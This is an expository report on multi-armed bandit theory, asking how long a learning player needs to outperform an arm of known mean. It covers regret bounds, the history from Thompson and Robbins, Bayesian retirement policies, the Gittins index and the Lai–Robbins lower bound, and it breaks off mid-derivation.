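# Regret-minimising bandit algorithms and the horizon needed to beat a known arm

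## A learning player and an arm whose average is known

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. In each round a player picks one of several options, called "arms", and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. The player does not know these averages and learns about an arm only by playing it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. The statistician Herbert Robbins, whose 1952 paper gave the problem its modern form, pictured a gambler choosing among such machines. The pathologist William R. Thompson had already studied the choice between medical treatments in 1933. Applications now include clinical trials, web design, online advertising and the choice of radio channels.

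Often the player knows one arm's average reward in advance. A hospital knows the success rate of its standard treatment from thousands of earlier patients, and an online shop knows what share of visitors buys from the current version of its page. Such an arm is a safe arm, and an arm with an unknown average is a risky arm. Trying a risky arm means putting part of the safe arm's predictable income at stake in the hope of finding something better.

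Many bandit algorithms for the experimenting player have been proven to keep total reward close to what the best arm would have given. These guarantees also imply that the player will beat the safe arm, but only over a long enough run, and the length needed depends on how much better the best arm is than the safe one.

### Means, gaps and regret

The game has K arms, including the safe arm, and lasts T rounds, where T is called the horizon. Each play of arm i yields a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently of earlier rounds from a fixed distribution with mean μ_i. The safe arm has mean μ0. The player knows this mean but nothing else about the safe arm's rewards, which may vary from play to play like those of any other arm. The player receives bandit feedback, meaning that after each round they see only the reward of the arm they played.

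Write μ_best for the highest of the means. The gap of arm i is Δ_i = μ_best − μ_i, the average loss from playing arm i once instead of the best arm. Regret adds up these losses over the whole game:

R_T = T · μ_best − (expected total reward of the player).

A short calculation turns this definition into a count of plays. Let N_i be the number of times the player chooses arm i. It is a random number, because the player's choices depend on earlier rewards. Every play of arm i brings μ_i on average, so the expected total reward is the sum over all arms of μ_i · E[N_i], where E stands for the expected value. The plays add up to T, so T · μ_best is the sum of μ_best · E[N_i]. Subtracting arm by arm gives

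R_T = Σ Δ_i · E[N_i].

*Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning* (Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) interprets this sum as the average number of mistakes, each weighted by its gap. Plays of the best arm add nothing to the sum, and the player can choose an arm with a tiny gap many times without adding much.

For example, a player may have one safe arm with mean 0.5, one risky arm with mean 0.6 and three risky arms with mean 0.4. The player does not know at the outset which risky arm has the higher mean. The gaps are 0.1 for the safe arm, 0 for the good risky arm and 0.2 for each bad one. If the player rotates through the arms for 100 rounds, each is played 20 times and the regret is 20 × 0.1 + 60 × 0.2 = 14.

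Rotation loses 0.14 per round however long it runs. The usual minimum requirement for a learning algorithm is sublinear regret, meaning that R_T grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates this as the player choosing a best arm almost all the time as the horizon grows. Belmega and colleagues call this property by its common name, "no regret", which is slightly misleading because the total regret may still grow without limit.

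### Ahead of the safe arm

The advantage g is the best arm's mean minus the safe arm's mean, g = μ_best − μ0. It is simply the safe arm's own gap. The surplus is the player's expected total reward minus T · μ0, the income from never leaving the safe arm. Since the expected total reward equals T · μ_best − R_T,

surplus = T · g − R_T.

The player is therefore ahead of the safe arm in expectation exactly when R_T is smaller than T · g. Someone who knew the best arm from the start would finish T · g ahead of the safe arm, and regret is how far the learner falls short of that person. In the five-arm example, the rotating player loses an average of 0.14 per round against the best arm, while g is only 0.1, so the player falls another 0.04 behind the safe arm per round.

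Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, make the same comparison for a player who begins with records from an earlier policy. They measure regret against both the mean μ0 of that policy and the best arm. The two measures differ by T times the advantage, so regret against the earlier policy never exceeds ordinary regret. If there are very many records and they all come from one arm, the earlier policy is in effect a safe arm. Their analysis favours an exploring algorithm for long horizons and a cautious one for short horizons when the records cover the arms unevenly. With a horizon of one round, for example, the player has no later round in which to use what it learns, but an algorithm that is optimistic about unknown arms would still choose an arm without a record.

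If regret is sublinear, the surplus per round tends to g. So if some arm is better than the safe one, the player eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, but sublinearity alone does not determine when. If the safe arm is the best arm, g is zero and the surplus equals −R_T, so no horizon is long enough for the player to get ahead.

### From a regret bound to a number of rounds

A date requires an explicit bound. Suppose that an algorithm's regret never exceeds C · T^a, with a constant C and an exponent a between 0 and 1. The surplus is certainly positive once C · T^a is smaller than T · g, that is, once

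T > (C/g)^(1/(1−a)).

The break-even horizon of a regret bound is the horizon from which the bound guarantees a positive surplus. It is (C/g)² for regret of order √T and (C/g)³ for regret of order T^(2/3). Many other bounds have the form c · (ln T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap of the problem at hand. These guarantee a positive surplus once T/ln T exceeds c/(g · Δ), a condition that has no simple closed-form solution but is easy to solve numerically.

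Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, derive bounds of all three shapes for a simple algorithm called explore-then-commit. The player tries each arm m times, compares the averages, and plays the winner for the rest of the game. The player may commit to the wrong arm if m is too small, or lose the gain to the trials if m is too large. With two arms, a player who knows the size of the gap, but not which arm is better, can choose m to keep regret below roughly 4(ln T)/Δ, and also below 2.5√T whatever the size of the gap (both up to an extra term of at most 1). A player who does not know the gap can keep regret below 2T^(2/3) by setting m = T^(2/3). The table converts these bounds into break-even horizons for two sizes of advantage, and its last row assumes that Δ equals g.

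| Bound on regret | Condition for a positive surplus | g = 0.1 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5√T | T > (2.5/g)² | 625 | 62,500 |
| 2T^(2/3) | T > (2/g)³ | 8,000 | 8,000,000 |
| 4(ln T)/Δ | T/ln T > 4/g² | 3,233 | about 527,000 |

An advantage ten times smaller multiplies the horizon by a hundred in the first row and by a thousand in the second. Not knowing the gap makes the horizon much longer for explore-then-commit, but not for learning algorithms in general. UCB1 and Exp3, which date from 1995 to 2002, do not require the gap as an input and still have regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

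The constants matter as much as the exponents, and they depend partly on the proof. Hardt and Recht use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent rewards is far from its mean, but they apply it as if the rewards ranged more widely than from 0 to 1. Using the exact range and adjusting m to match reduces the constant from 2.5 to about 1.2 and the 625 rounds to about 150. Their logarithmic bound is also sharper in its original form, which has ln(TΔ²/4) + 1 in place of ln T. Keeping that expression reduces the 3,233 rounds in the last row to about 430. These break-even horizons are calculated from bounds, so a better proof can shorten them with hardly any change in what the player does.

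At the break-even horizon T_b, the guaranteed surplus is zero. Beyond it, a regret bound of the form C · T^a guarantees at least a fraction 1 − (T_b/T)^(1−a) of the possible gain T · g. With √T regret, the player is guaranteed half of the possible gain at four times the break-even horizon and nine tenths at a hundred times.

In practice the player does not know g and so cannot calculate the horizon in advance, but the inequality can still show how large g must be to guarantee a gain over a given horizon. With a bound of 2.5√T and 10,000 rounds to play, regret is at most 250, or 0.025 per round, so the bound guarantees a gain only if the best arm beats the safe arm by more than 0.025. Hardt and Recht remark that when a gap is too small to detect, regret that grows in proportion to T may be acceptable. This also applies to a player who always chooses the safe arm. If g is 0.001, that player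 forgoes at most 10 units of reward in 10,000 rounds.

### What each play adds or takes away

The inequality R_T < T · g is exact, but a bound on R_T usually is not. There is another way to write the surplus, which needs no bound at all. The expected total reward is the sum of μ_i · E[N_i], and the income from the safe arm is μ0 times the same total number of plays. Hence

surplus = Σ E[N_i] · (μ_i − μ0).

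Playing an arm better than the safe arm adds to the surplus, playing a worse arm reduces it, and playing the safe arm leaves it unchanged. Each play of the safe arm still adds g to the regret, so a player who chooses it in every round has a surplus of zero but a regret of T · g. That regret is linear in T, which is a failure by the usual standard of bandit theory.

Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, treat the same account as a budget. Their player wants to identify the best arm while keeping the running shortfall against a baseline of known mean μ0 below a fixed limit. The player can compare with the baseline but cannot choose it. Rewards above μ0 replenish the budget and rewards below it drain it. If the player samples a group of arms equally often, the expected shortfall per play is the group's average gap minus the advantage. For the four risky arms of the example, this is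 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05. If the player then discards two of the bad arms, the remaining pair averages 0.5, which matches the baseline, so further plays use none of the budget on average. The early rounds of such a search drain the budget most, so Nouli and colleagues allot a larger share of it to them.

Counting losses but ignoring gains can make an arm look worse than the baseline when it is actually better. Suppose each reward is either 1 or 0. The arm with mean 0.6 gives 0 in 40 per cent of its plays, falling 0.5 short of the baseline each time, so counting only the shortfalls gives an average loss of 0.2 per play. With gains included, the arm beats the baseline by an average of 0.1 per play.

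### One risky arm

With a single risky arm of mean μ_1, the only term in the sum that can differ from zero is E[N_1] · (μ_1 − μ0), and the player's policy cannot change its sign. At any horizon, every policy therefore does at least as well in expectation as always playing the safe arm if the risky arm is better, and no better than that if the risky arm is worse.

Suppose the two arms have means 0.5 and 0.6, and the first is the safe one. The bound 2.5√T guarantees a gain only after the 625 rounds given in the table, but the player is ahead in expectation from the first play of the better arm. The break-even horizon is therefore a sufficient condition for a gain, but not a necessary one. The player can have an early deficit in expectation only by playing an arm worse than the safe arm.

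A player can beat the known arm on average without achieving sublinear regret. Suppose the same two arms give rewards of 1 or 0, and a greedy player stays with the risky arm as long as it has at least as many successes as failures, and otherwise returns to the safe arm for good. By the classical gambler's ruin formula, the player eventually gives up the better arm with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Average regret per round therefore tends to 0.067 rather than zero. In the remaining third of cases, the player earns an extra 0.1 per round indefinitely, so the average surplus over the safe arm tends to 0.033 per round.

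The argument carries over to more arms. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, split the regret of greedy policies into a start-up term that does not depend on T and a term proportional to T, which comes from settling permanently on the wrong arm. The second term is T times the sum, over the inferior arms, of each arm's gap times the probability of settling on it. If that sum is below g, a greedy player beats the safe arm in the long run despite linear regret. However, the player has no guarantee that covers every set of means, because the probability of settling on a wrong arm depends on the means. Zhou and colleagues argue that this risk may be worth taking over a limited horizon, since the exploration needed to remove it also sacrifices reward.

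The case of one risky arm is not trivial, however, because the player does not know whether that arm is better or worse than the known one. The blog post *Bandit theory part I* (2016) uses a standard version in which one arm pays 1 with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 + Δ or 1/2 − Δ. After τ plays of the uncertain arm, the chance of guessing the sign wrong is still of the order of exp(−τΔ²), up to a constant in the exponent, so the player needs some multiple of 1/Δ² plays to be reasonably sure. If the arm turns out to be bad, each of those plays has lost Δ in expected reward, and later rounds cannot recover the loss.

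### Five arms, two sets of means

The five-arm example does allow a deficit followed by a recovery. Each play of the good arm adds 0.1 to the expected surplus, each play of a bad arm subtracts 0.1, and plays of the safe arm leave it unchanged. The player is therefore ahead as soon as the expected number of plays of the 0.6 arm exceeds that of the three 0.4 arms combined. Equal sampling of all five arms averages 0.46 per round, compared with 0.5 for the safe arm.

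Suppose that an explore-then-commit player skips the safe arm, tries each of the four risky arms 80 times, and then stays with the one that has the best record. After these 320 rounds the player has played the good arm 80 times and the bad arms 240 times, and the expected surplus is −16. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a particular bad arm has a record at least as good as the good arm's is at most exp(−80 × 0.2²), about 0.041, so the player commits to one of the three bad arms with probability at most 0.122. From then on the expected surplus grows by at least 0.1 × (0.878 − 0.122), or about 0.076 per round, and the deficit is gone by round 532. A player who always picked the right arm after the trials would still need 160 rounds to recover 16 units, so the expected surplus returns to zero between rounds 480 and 532. These figures are averages over many repetitions, and an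 unlucky player may be behind for much longer.

A second version of the example keeps the structure but moves the means closer together, to 0.50 for the safe arm, 0.51 for the good arm and 0.49 for each of the three bad arms. The good arm's advantage is now 0.01, and equal sampling averages 0.496, only slightly below the safe arm's mean. For the same reliability, the player must try each risky arm 8,000 times instead of 80, because the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality contains the square of the difference between the arms. The crossing point moves to between 48,000 and about 53,200 rounds. The expected deficit peaks at 160, ten times as large as before, although each play of a bad arm now loses only a tenth as much.

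## 1933 to 1979: one unknown arm against one known arm

The crossing points in the five-arm example come from an explicit bound on the probability of picking the wrong arm. The first papers on bandit problems gave rules for choosing between arms but no such bounds, so readers could not have used them to work out when learning would become worthwhile.

In 1933 Thompson objected to the usual way of comparing two medical treatments, which was to favour neither until enough data had come in and then drop one. He proposed giving each treatment to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one. Thompson explains this choice in *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935). Let P be the probability that the first treatment is better, and f the share of patients who receive it. A patient wrongly gets the first treatment with probability (1 − P) · f and wrongly gets the second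 with probability P · (1 − f). These risks are equal only if f = P.

Calculating P by hand was laborious, so Thompson built a device to make the random choice. He filled a cardboard box with shiny ball bearings for the first treatment and dulled ones for the second, using one more ball of each kind than the number of times he had used that treatment. He shook the box, let the balls line up, and counted each kind along the row. Each treatment's target was one more ball than its number of failures, and the next trial went to the treatment whose balls reached their target first. In two simulated runs of 100 trials, where one treatment had a success rate of 1/4 and the other 1/2, this procedure used the worse treatment 23 and 14 times. The regret was 5.75 and 3.5, compared with 12.5 for an even split.

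Thompson did not prove a limit on the loss, and his rule does not depend on how many patients are still to come. Suppose the safe arm has mean 0.6 and the player considers every success rate of the risky arm equally likely. The player would then try the risky arm with probability 0.4, whether one round remained or a million. Researchers proved only in the 2010s that the rule, now called Thompson sampling, has low regret.

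### What Robbins proved

According to Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, Robbins seems not to have known of Thompson's work. Unlike Thompson, he attached no probabilities to the unknown means. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) considers a player who has two coins of unknown bias, wins a dollar for each head, and wants to win as many dollars as possible in n tosses.

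His first rule is to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. If the coins show heads with probabilities α and β, the long-run average is (α + β − 2αβ)/(2 − α − β). The worst case is 17.2 cents per toss below the better coin, when one coin never shows heads and the other does so with probability 0.586. Picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50 cents per toss. But the rule uses only the last toss, so it never stops making mistakes. With a safe arm of 0.5, its long-run average is 0.556 per round if the risky arm is 0.6 and 0.455 if the risky arm is 0.4.

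The player does learn under the second rule. Robbins reserves two sparse sequences of rounds for compulsory trials, one for each arm, and in all other rounds the player chooses the arm with the higher average so far. The sequences never end, but they make up a vanishing share of all rounds. Each arm therefore gets infinitely many trials, and by the law of large numbers both averages converge to the true means. From some round on, the better arm has the higher average. The compulsory trials become too rare to affect the player's average reward, which tends to the better arm's mean, whatever the two means are. In this report's terms, Robbins had proved that sublinear regret is possible.

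The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and hence no horizon. It holds, for example, if the compulsory trials fall on the powers of two, alternating between the arms. Each arm then gets only ten compulsory trials in the first million rounds, so a good arm that starts with a few failures may go unused for most of that time. For each rule and each n, Robbins defined the largest average loss per toss over all pairs of coins. He wrote that it would be interesting to know the smallest value any rule could achieve, but left the question open.

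The same paper contains an early version of the safe arm, in which the player pays a fixed amount c for each toss and may stop at any time. Robbins points out that this is a special case of a problem with three populations. Not tossing saves c for certain, so it acts as a third arm whose value the player knows.

### Why the player stops at most once

The bandit problem is hard when both arms are unknown. Jacko quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's story that Allied analysts wore themselves out on it during the Second World War, until somebody suggested dropping it over Germany as a weapon of intellectual sabotage. The problem is much easier when one of the two arms is known.

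Two papers studied sequential choice in 1956. Bradt, Johnson and Karlin considered a fixed number of observations in *On Sequential Designs for Maximizing the Sum of n Observations*. Richard Bellman considered an endless sequence of discounted rewards and assumed that one success rate was known. In the Bayesian form of the problem, the player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible means of the risky arm, and updates it after every play of that arm. The player aims to maximise the expected total reward, averaged over the prior.

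Playing the safe arm teaches the player nothing, since its mean is already known. Under any policy that mixes the two arms over T rounds, whether the player returns to the risky arm after its k-th play can therefore depend only on the k results so far. (The policy might also toss a coin, but that cannot improve it.) The player could make all the risky plays at the start, in the same number and with the same results, and all the safe plays at the end, without changing the total reward. So there is always an optimal policy that plays the risky arm first, gives it up at most once, and stays with the safe arm from then on. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*, call this a retirement policy.

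The remaining decision is when to retire. Solving this also determines whether an untested arm is worth a single try, because the best time to retire may be before the first round.

### Working backwards from the last round

Suppose each play of the risky arm gives a success, worth 1, or a failure, worth 0. Suppose also that the player's prior is uniform, meaning that all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After s successes in k plays, the expected success rate is (s + 1)/(k + 2). It is 1/2 before the first play, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

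With one round left, the risky arm has an expected reward of 1/2 and the safe arm has an expected reward of μ0. The player should try the risky arm if μ0 is below 1/2.

With two rounds left, the player can use the first result to choose the second arm. Take a safe arm with μ0 between 1/3 and 2/3. After a success the player stays with the risky arm, which is now worth 2/3, and after a failure switches to the safe arm. The expected total from trying the risky arm is

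1/2 + (1/2) · (2/3) + (1/2) · μ0 = 5/6 + μ0/2.

Two rounds on the safe arm yield 2μ0. Trying the risky arm is better if 5/6 exceeds (3/2) · μ0, that is, if μ0 is below 5/9.

With three rounds left, the player needs the value of the last two rounds after each possible first result. Let μ0 lie between 1/2 and 7/10. After a failure, the risky arm's expected success rate is only 1/3, and the player retires for 2μ0. After a success, the player tries the arm again. A second success raises the expected rate to 3/4 and the player stays, whereas a failure brings it back to 1/2 and the player retires. These two rounds are worth

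2/3 + (2/3) · (3/4) + (1/3) · μ0 = 7/6 + μ0/3.

The whole three-round game, starting with the risky arm, is therefore worth

1/2 + (1/2) · (7/6 + μ0/3) + (1/2) · 2μ0 = 13/12 + (7/6) · μ0.

This exceeds 3μ0 if μ0 is below 13/22. The same procedure gives the thresholds for longer games.

| Rounds left | Try the untested arm if μ0 is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 |
| 3 | 13/22 ≈ 0.591 |
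| 4 | 77/125 = 0.616 |
| 5 | 89/140 ≈ 0.636 |
| 10 | about 0.698 |

The threshold rises because each play also provides information, which is more valuable when more rounds remain to use it. Take μ0 = 0.55 and two rounds. Playing the risky arm first lowers the expected reward in that round by 0.05. Half the time it succeeds, and the player then expects 2/3 instead of 0.55 in the second round, a gain of 0.117. The expected gain is therefore 0.058, slightly more than the 0.05 lost. With only one round left, the player would lose the same 0.05 and have no later round in which to recover it.

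The thresholds in the table can also be read as ratios. If a retirement policy makes N risky plays, its expected surplus over the safe arm is its expected number of successes minus μ0 · E[N]. This is positive when expected successes divided by expected plays exceed μ0, so the threshold is the largest such ratio that any retirement policy can reach within the horizon. For up to four rounds, the best policy is to quit at the first failure. Under a uniform prior, the first k plays all succeed with probability 1/(k + 1), so for three rounds the ratio is (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 13/22. A longer horizon allows every policy that a shorter one does, so the largest ratio cannot fall as the horizon grows. At five rounds, the best policy no longer always quits at the first failure. After three successes and a failure, the expected success rate is 2/3, still above the threshold, so the player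 continues.

Under a uniform prior, the risky arm is worth trying against any safe arm with a mean below 1, provided there are enough rounds. Let μ0 be 0.9. A simple policy drops the risky arm at the first failure in its first 18 plays, and keeps it to the end if all 18 succeed. The trial phase yields on average 0.60 fewer successes than the safe arm would. All 18 plays succeed with probability 1/19, and the arm's expected success rate is then 0.95, a gain of 0.05 per remaining round. This policy beats the safe arm on average from a horizon of 246 rounds, and the optimal policy does so no later. In about 18 cases out of 19 the player returns to the safe arm, usually after a small loss, so the average gain comes entirely from the rare arm that succeeds on all 18 plays.

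A computer can do the same arithmetic for longer horizons. Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that, with a uniform or similar prior, the value of the remaining game depends only on the number of plays and successes so far, so the work grows as T². With two unknown arms, these counts must be tracked for both, and Jacko shows how quickly the problem grows. His program could store the complete optimal policy for up to 1,440 rounds on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

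### The Gittins index

Bellman's version has no last round. A reward k rounds from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The expected total reward is the same as in an undiscounted game that ends after each round with probability 1 − γ. Such a game lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average, which is ten rounds for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99.

The threshold carries over to the discounted game. For a risky arm with a given record, it is the safe mean at which the player is indifferent between retiring at once and playing the risky arm at least once more. This value is called the arm's Gittins index, after the statistician John Gittins. For an untested success/failure arm with a uniform prior and γ = 0.9, tables give an index of 0.7029. This is very close to the 0.698 for a fixed horizon of ten rounds, so the discount factor has much the same effect as the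 horizon. But a fixed horizon shrinks with each round, whereas a discounted game always has the same expected length remaining, so an arm's index changes only when the player plays that arm. After a round on the safe arm, the player faces the same decision as before, which is a second reason for stopping at most once.

Gittins and David Jones discovered in 1974 that the index also solves the problem with several independent risky arms, and Gittins developed the theory in a 1979 paper. The player calculates each arm's index as if that arm and a safe one were the only options, then plays the arm with the highest index. A safe arm's index is μ0. This reduces one large problem to several small ones, but the proof of optimality requires an endless game with constant discounting. As Jacko notes, the rule is only an approximation for a fixed horizon, and with a fixed discount factor it tends to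 explore less than the optimal policy.

Like the greedy player in the previous section, the optimal Bayesian player may permanently abandon a better arm. Suppose γ is 0.9, the safe arm has mean 0.6 and the untested arm's true success rate is 0.8. Under a uniform prior, the player tries the untested arm, because 0.7029 is more than 0.6. If the first play fails, as it does one time in five, the player retires. This is the right decision under the player's prior, since most arms that fail at once are worse than 0.6, but it makes the regret linear. Jacko describes the same divide between schools of research. The school that Robbins founded puts finding the better arm first, however much reward that sacrifices, while the Bayesian schools trade learning against reward according to the horizon or the discount factor.

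### Testing first and committing later

Clinical trials usually separate learning which treatment is better from using it. In 1963, the statistician Francis Anscombe proposed a model in which a known number of patients need treatment. Some take part in a trial, and the rest receive the treatment that did better in it. Explore-then-commit, the algorithm behind the bounds in the previous section, is a version of this design with a trial of fixed size.

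With a safe arm, only the risky arm needs testing. The player tries it m times, compares its average with μ0, and plays the apparent winner for the remaining T − m rounds. Let Δ be the difference between the two means. For rewards between 0 and 1, a tail bound that Lattimore and Szepesvári derive puts the probability of a wrong verdict at no more than exp(−2mΔ²). The test itself costs at most mΔ, and a wrong verdict at most TΔ, so

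R_T ≤ mΔ + TΔ · exp(−2mΔ²).

If the player knows Δ, but not which arm is better, the best choice is m = ln(2TΔ²)/(2Δ²), provided that 2TΔ² is greater than 1. Up to rounding, the bound becomes

R_T ≤ (ln(2TΔ²) + 1)/(2Δ).

With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.1, the test takes 265 plays and the regret is at most about 31.5. If the player knew neither mean, the test would take about 460 plays of each arm, or about 921 rounds in total, and the bound would be 56. With one mean known but a gap of 0.01, the test takes 3,466 of the 10,000 rounds, and the bound of 85 is only slightly better than the 100 units the player could lose by choosing an arm blindly and keeping it.

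A player who does not know Δ has to choose one m for all gaps. A large gap makes a long test expensive, with a cost of up to m when Δ is close to 1. A gap near 1/(2√m) is the most dangerous for the verdict, being small enough to miss and large enough to matter. The loss from wrong verdicts can then reach about 0.3 · T/√m. Adding the two worst cases gives

R_T ≤ m + 0.3 · T/√m,

which is smallest when m is about 0.28 · T^(2/3). The regret bound is then about 0.85 · T^(2/3), or 396 units in 10,000 rounds. The power 2/3 comes from having to fix the length of the test before seeing any data. With a very bad arm, a few dozen plays would have been enough, but the player must complete all 132.

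### A guarantee without a prior

Letting the results decide when the test ends removes this weakness, and it does not take a prior to do so. Lattimore and Szepesvári give a stopping rule for one unknown arm which, adjusted to rewards between 0 and 1, has the player retire after t plays if

(average of the risky arm) + √(ln T/t) ≤ μ0.

The left-hand side is a cautious upper estimate of the risky arm's mean. If the arm is better than μ0, the estimate falls this low at any given t with probability at most 1/T². Over T rounds the player wrongly retires with probability at most 1/T, and since that mistake loses at most TΔ, the regret is at most Δ. If the arm is worse, the player retires after roughly (ln T)/Δ² plays, with a regret of order (ln T)/Δ. With a safe arm of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the player drops an arm with mean 0.4 after about 920 plays, for a regret of about 92, and keeps an arm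 with mean 0.6 to the end with probability at least 0.9999.

The Bayesian calculation uses a prior to determine whether trying the unknown arm is worth the reward the player expects to lose by it. It can therefore favour a trial that will probably fail, or drop an arm that is worth testing for longer. The resulting policy maximises expected reward if the prior is right, but its thresholds carry no guarantee for the arm at hand if the prior is wrong. A regret bound holds for every possible mean, including ones the player would have thought absurd, but achieving it requires testing poor arms for longer.

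Lattimore and Szepesvári compared the two approaches over 500 rounds, using a safe arm with mean 0.5. They tested the optimal Bayesian policy for a uniform prior against a tighter version of the stopping rule above. Neither had lower regret for every value of the unknown mean. The stopping rule, which uses no prior, consistently stopped playing the risky arm later than the Bayesian policy did, which lowers regret when that arm is better and raises it when it is worse. The Bayesian policy's regret was roughly the same on both sides of 0.5, as expected from a prior symmetric around that value.

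Robbins's open question belongs to the second approach because it concerns the smallest worst-case loss without any prior. *Batch Data Processing and Gaussian Two-Armed Bandit* (Kolnogorov, 2017) uses a theorem from game theory that the smallest worst-case regret equals the regret of an optimal Bayesian player who faces the least favourable prior. The Bayesian method can therefore give a worst-case guarantee if one can find that prior. For success/failure arms, however, an explicit solution is practically impossible to find once the horizon reaches five rounds.

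Walter Vogel had found in 1960 that, with two unknown success/failure arms, the smallest achievable worst-case regret grows as √T over long horizons. Kolnogorov puts this regret between about 0.306√T and 0.376√T as T grows, where the lower figure is a 1983 improvement by John Bather. Kolnogorov's own numerical solution, for normally distributed rewards with equal variance, gives about 0.32√T. Over 10,000 rounds, the bounds for success/failure arms are about 31 and 38 units.

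The gap Δ between the means that causes the most regret is about 1.9/√T, with both means close to 1/2. For 10,000 rounds it is 0.019. If the gap is much smaller, the player cannot tell the arms apart, but a wrong choice loses little. If it is much larger, the player recognises the better arm early. Detecting a gap takes some multiple of 1/Δ² plays, which is a fixed share of the T rounds when Δ is of order 1/√T. Each wrong play loses Δ on average, so the total loss is of order √T.

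Vogel's result gave the rate for Robbins's limit. The best possible worst-case loss per round falls as 1/√T, and at 10,000 rounds it is at most about 0.0038. A player using such a rule would beat the safe arm if the other arm were better by more than that, even if the player treated the safe arm as unknown. However, the constants hold only in the limit, so they are not guaranteed at any particular horizon. Lower bounds valid at every horizon were much weaker for a long time. The best one known for two arms in general was about 0.14√T until *A PDE-Based Analysis of the Symmetric Two-Armed Bernoulli Bandit* (2022) improved it.

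## 1985: why regret must grow with the logarithm of time

Vogel's √T applies to the pair of arms that causes the most regret at each horizon, and the gap between those arms shrinks as the horizon grows. For a fixed set of arms, regret can grow much more slowly. Robbins returned to the problem three decades after his first paper, with the statistician Tze Leung Lai. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985), they kept the arms fixed, let the horizon tend to infinity, and found the slowest growth of regret that an all-round algorithm can achieve.

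The result depends on how hard it is to mistake one arm for another, which the KL divergence measures. For two reward distributions P and Q, KL(P, Q) is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over rewards x from P. After n rewards from P, the data are typically about exp(n · KL) times as likely under P as under Q. If rewards are 1 or 0, with success rates p and q, the divergence is

kl(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

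For example, kl(0.4, 0.5) is about 0.020 and kl(0.4, 0.6) is about 0.081. Doubling the difference in means roughly quadruples the divergence, which is consistent with the number of plays needed to detect a gap Δ growing as 1/Δ².

Suppose that an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T, whatever the means of the arms are. The Lai–Robbins theorem states that the expected number of plays of each inferior arm i, divided by ln T, is then at least 1/KL_i in the limit, where KL_i is the divergence from arm i to the best arm. Each play of arm i costs Δ_i, so for large T

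R_T is at least about Σ (Δ_i/KL_i) · ln T.

For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the KL divergence between two arms whose means differ by Δ is Δ²/2. The player must therefore try an inferior arm about 2(ln T)/Δ² times, which adds about 2(ln T)/Δ to the regret. For success/failure arms with means near 1/2, the variance is about 1/4, so the regret is about (ln T)/(2Δ).

The logarithm comes from the need to avoid dismissing a good arm by mistake. Suppose the player gives up an arm after n disappointing plays. The best arm could also produce results that poor, with probability roughly exp(−n · KL), and the player would then lose an amount proportional to T. The expected loss, T · exp(−n · KL), stays small only if n is at least about (ln T)/KL.

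Lai and Robbins also constructed an algorithm that attains the limit. The leader is the arm with the highest average among those with at least a fixed share of all plays so far. The player considers the arms in rotation, playing the arm whose turn it is if an optimistic estimate of its mean reaches the leader's average, and the leader otherwise. Each inferior arm then gets (ln T)/KL_i plays, up to an error that becomes negligible relative to ln T.

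### Algorithms that do well everywhere

The theorem's condition on regret, often called "uniformly good", applies to every set of means that the player considers possible, including those far from the truth. Without it the theorem would be false, because a player who always chooses arm 1 has zero regret when arm 1 is the best. The condition excludes this player because their regret is linear when arm 2 is better.

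Robbins's 1952 requirement, that average reward tends to the best mean, is too weak for the theorem. A finite-horizon inequality in *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits* (2026) makes the reason visible. Take two problems that differ only in arm i, which is inferior in the first and the only best arm in the second. Let R and R' be the algorithm's regret in the two problems, and let m be the smaller of arm i's gap in the first and its lead in the second. Then in the first problem

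E[N_i] ≥ (ln T + ln(m/4) − ln(R + R'))/KL.

If both regrets are of order ln T, the last logarithm is negligible for large T, leaving the theorem's (ln T)/KL. If one of them is of order √T, its logarithm cancels half of ln T, and the inequality guarantees only half as many plays. If either regret is linear in T, its logarithm cancels all of ln T. The Bayesian player of the previous section, who abandons an untested arm for good after one failure, has linear regret.

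### The proof from one inequality

The original proof estimated the probabilities of specially chosen events. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, replaced most of this work with a general inequality. Consider any two bandit problems with the same number of arms, and run the same algorithm on both. The algorithm produces a record of the arms played and the rewards received. Given the same past record, it chooses the next arm with the same probabilities in either problem, so the choices themselves do not help to tell the problems apart. Only the rewards do. Every play of arm i adds the divergence between the two versions of that arm, and the divergence between the complete records is

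Σ E[N_i] · KL(arm i in the first problem, arm i in the second).

The record can be summarised by one number Z between 0 and 1. Summarising data cannot make two distributions easier to distinguish, so the sum above is at least kl(E[Z], E'[Z]), where E and E' are the expected values in the first and second problem. The more the algorithm's behaviour, as measured by Z, differs between the two problems, the larger this lower bound on expected plays times divergence per play.

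To obtain the lower bound, leave all arms unchanged except one inferior arm i, and raise its mean above μ_best. Let Z be the share of rounds in which the player chooses arm i. A good algorithm must keep this share close to 0 in the first problem and close to 1 in the second. Write N for the expected plays of arm i in the first problem and M for the expected plays of all other arms in the second. The inequality then gives

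N · KL ≥ (1 − N/T) · ln(T/M) − ln 2.

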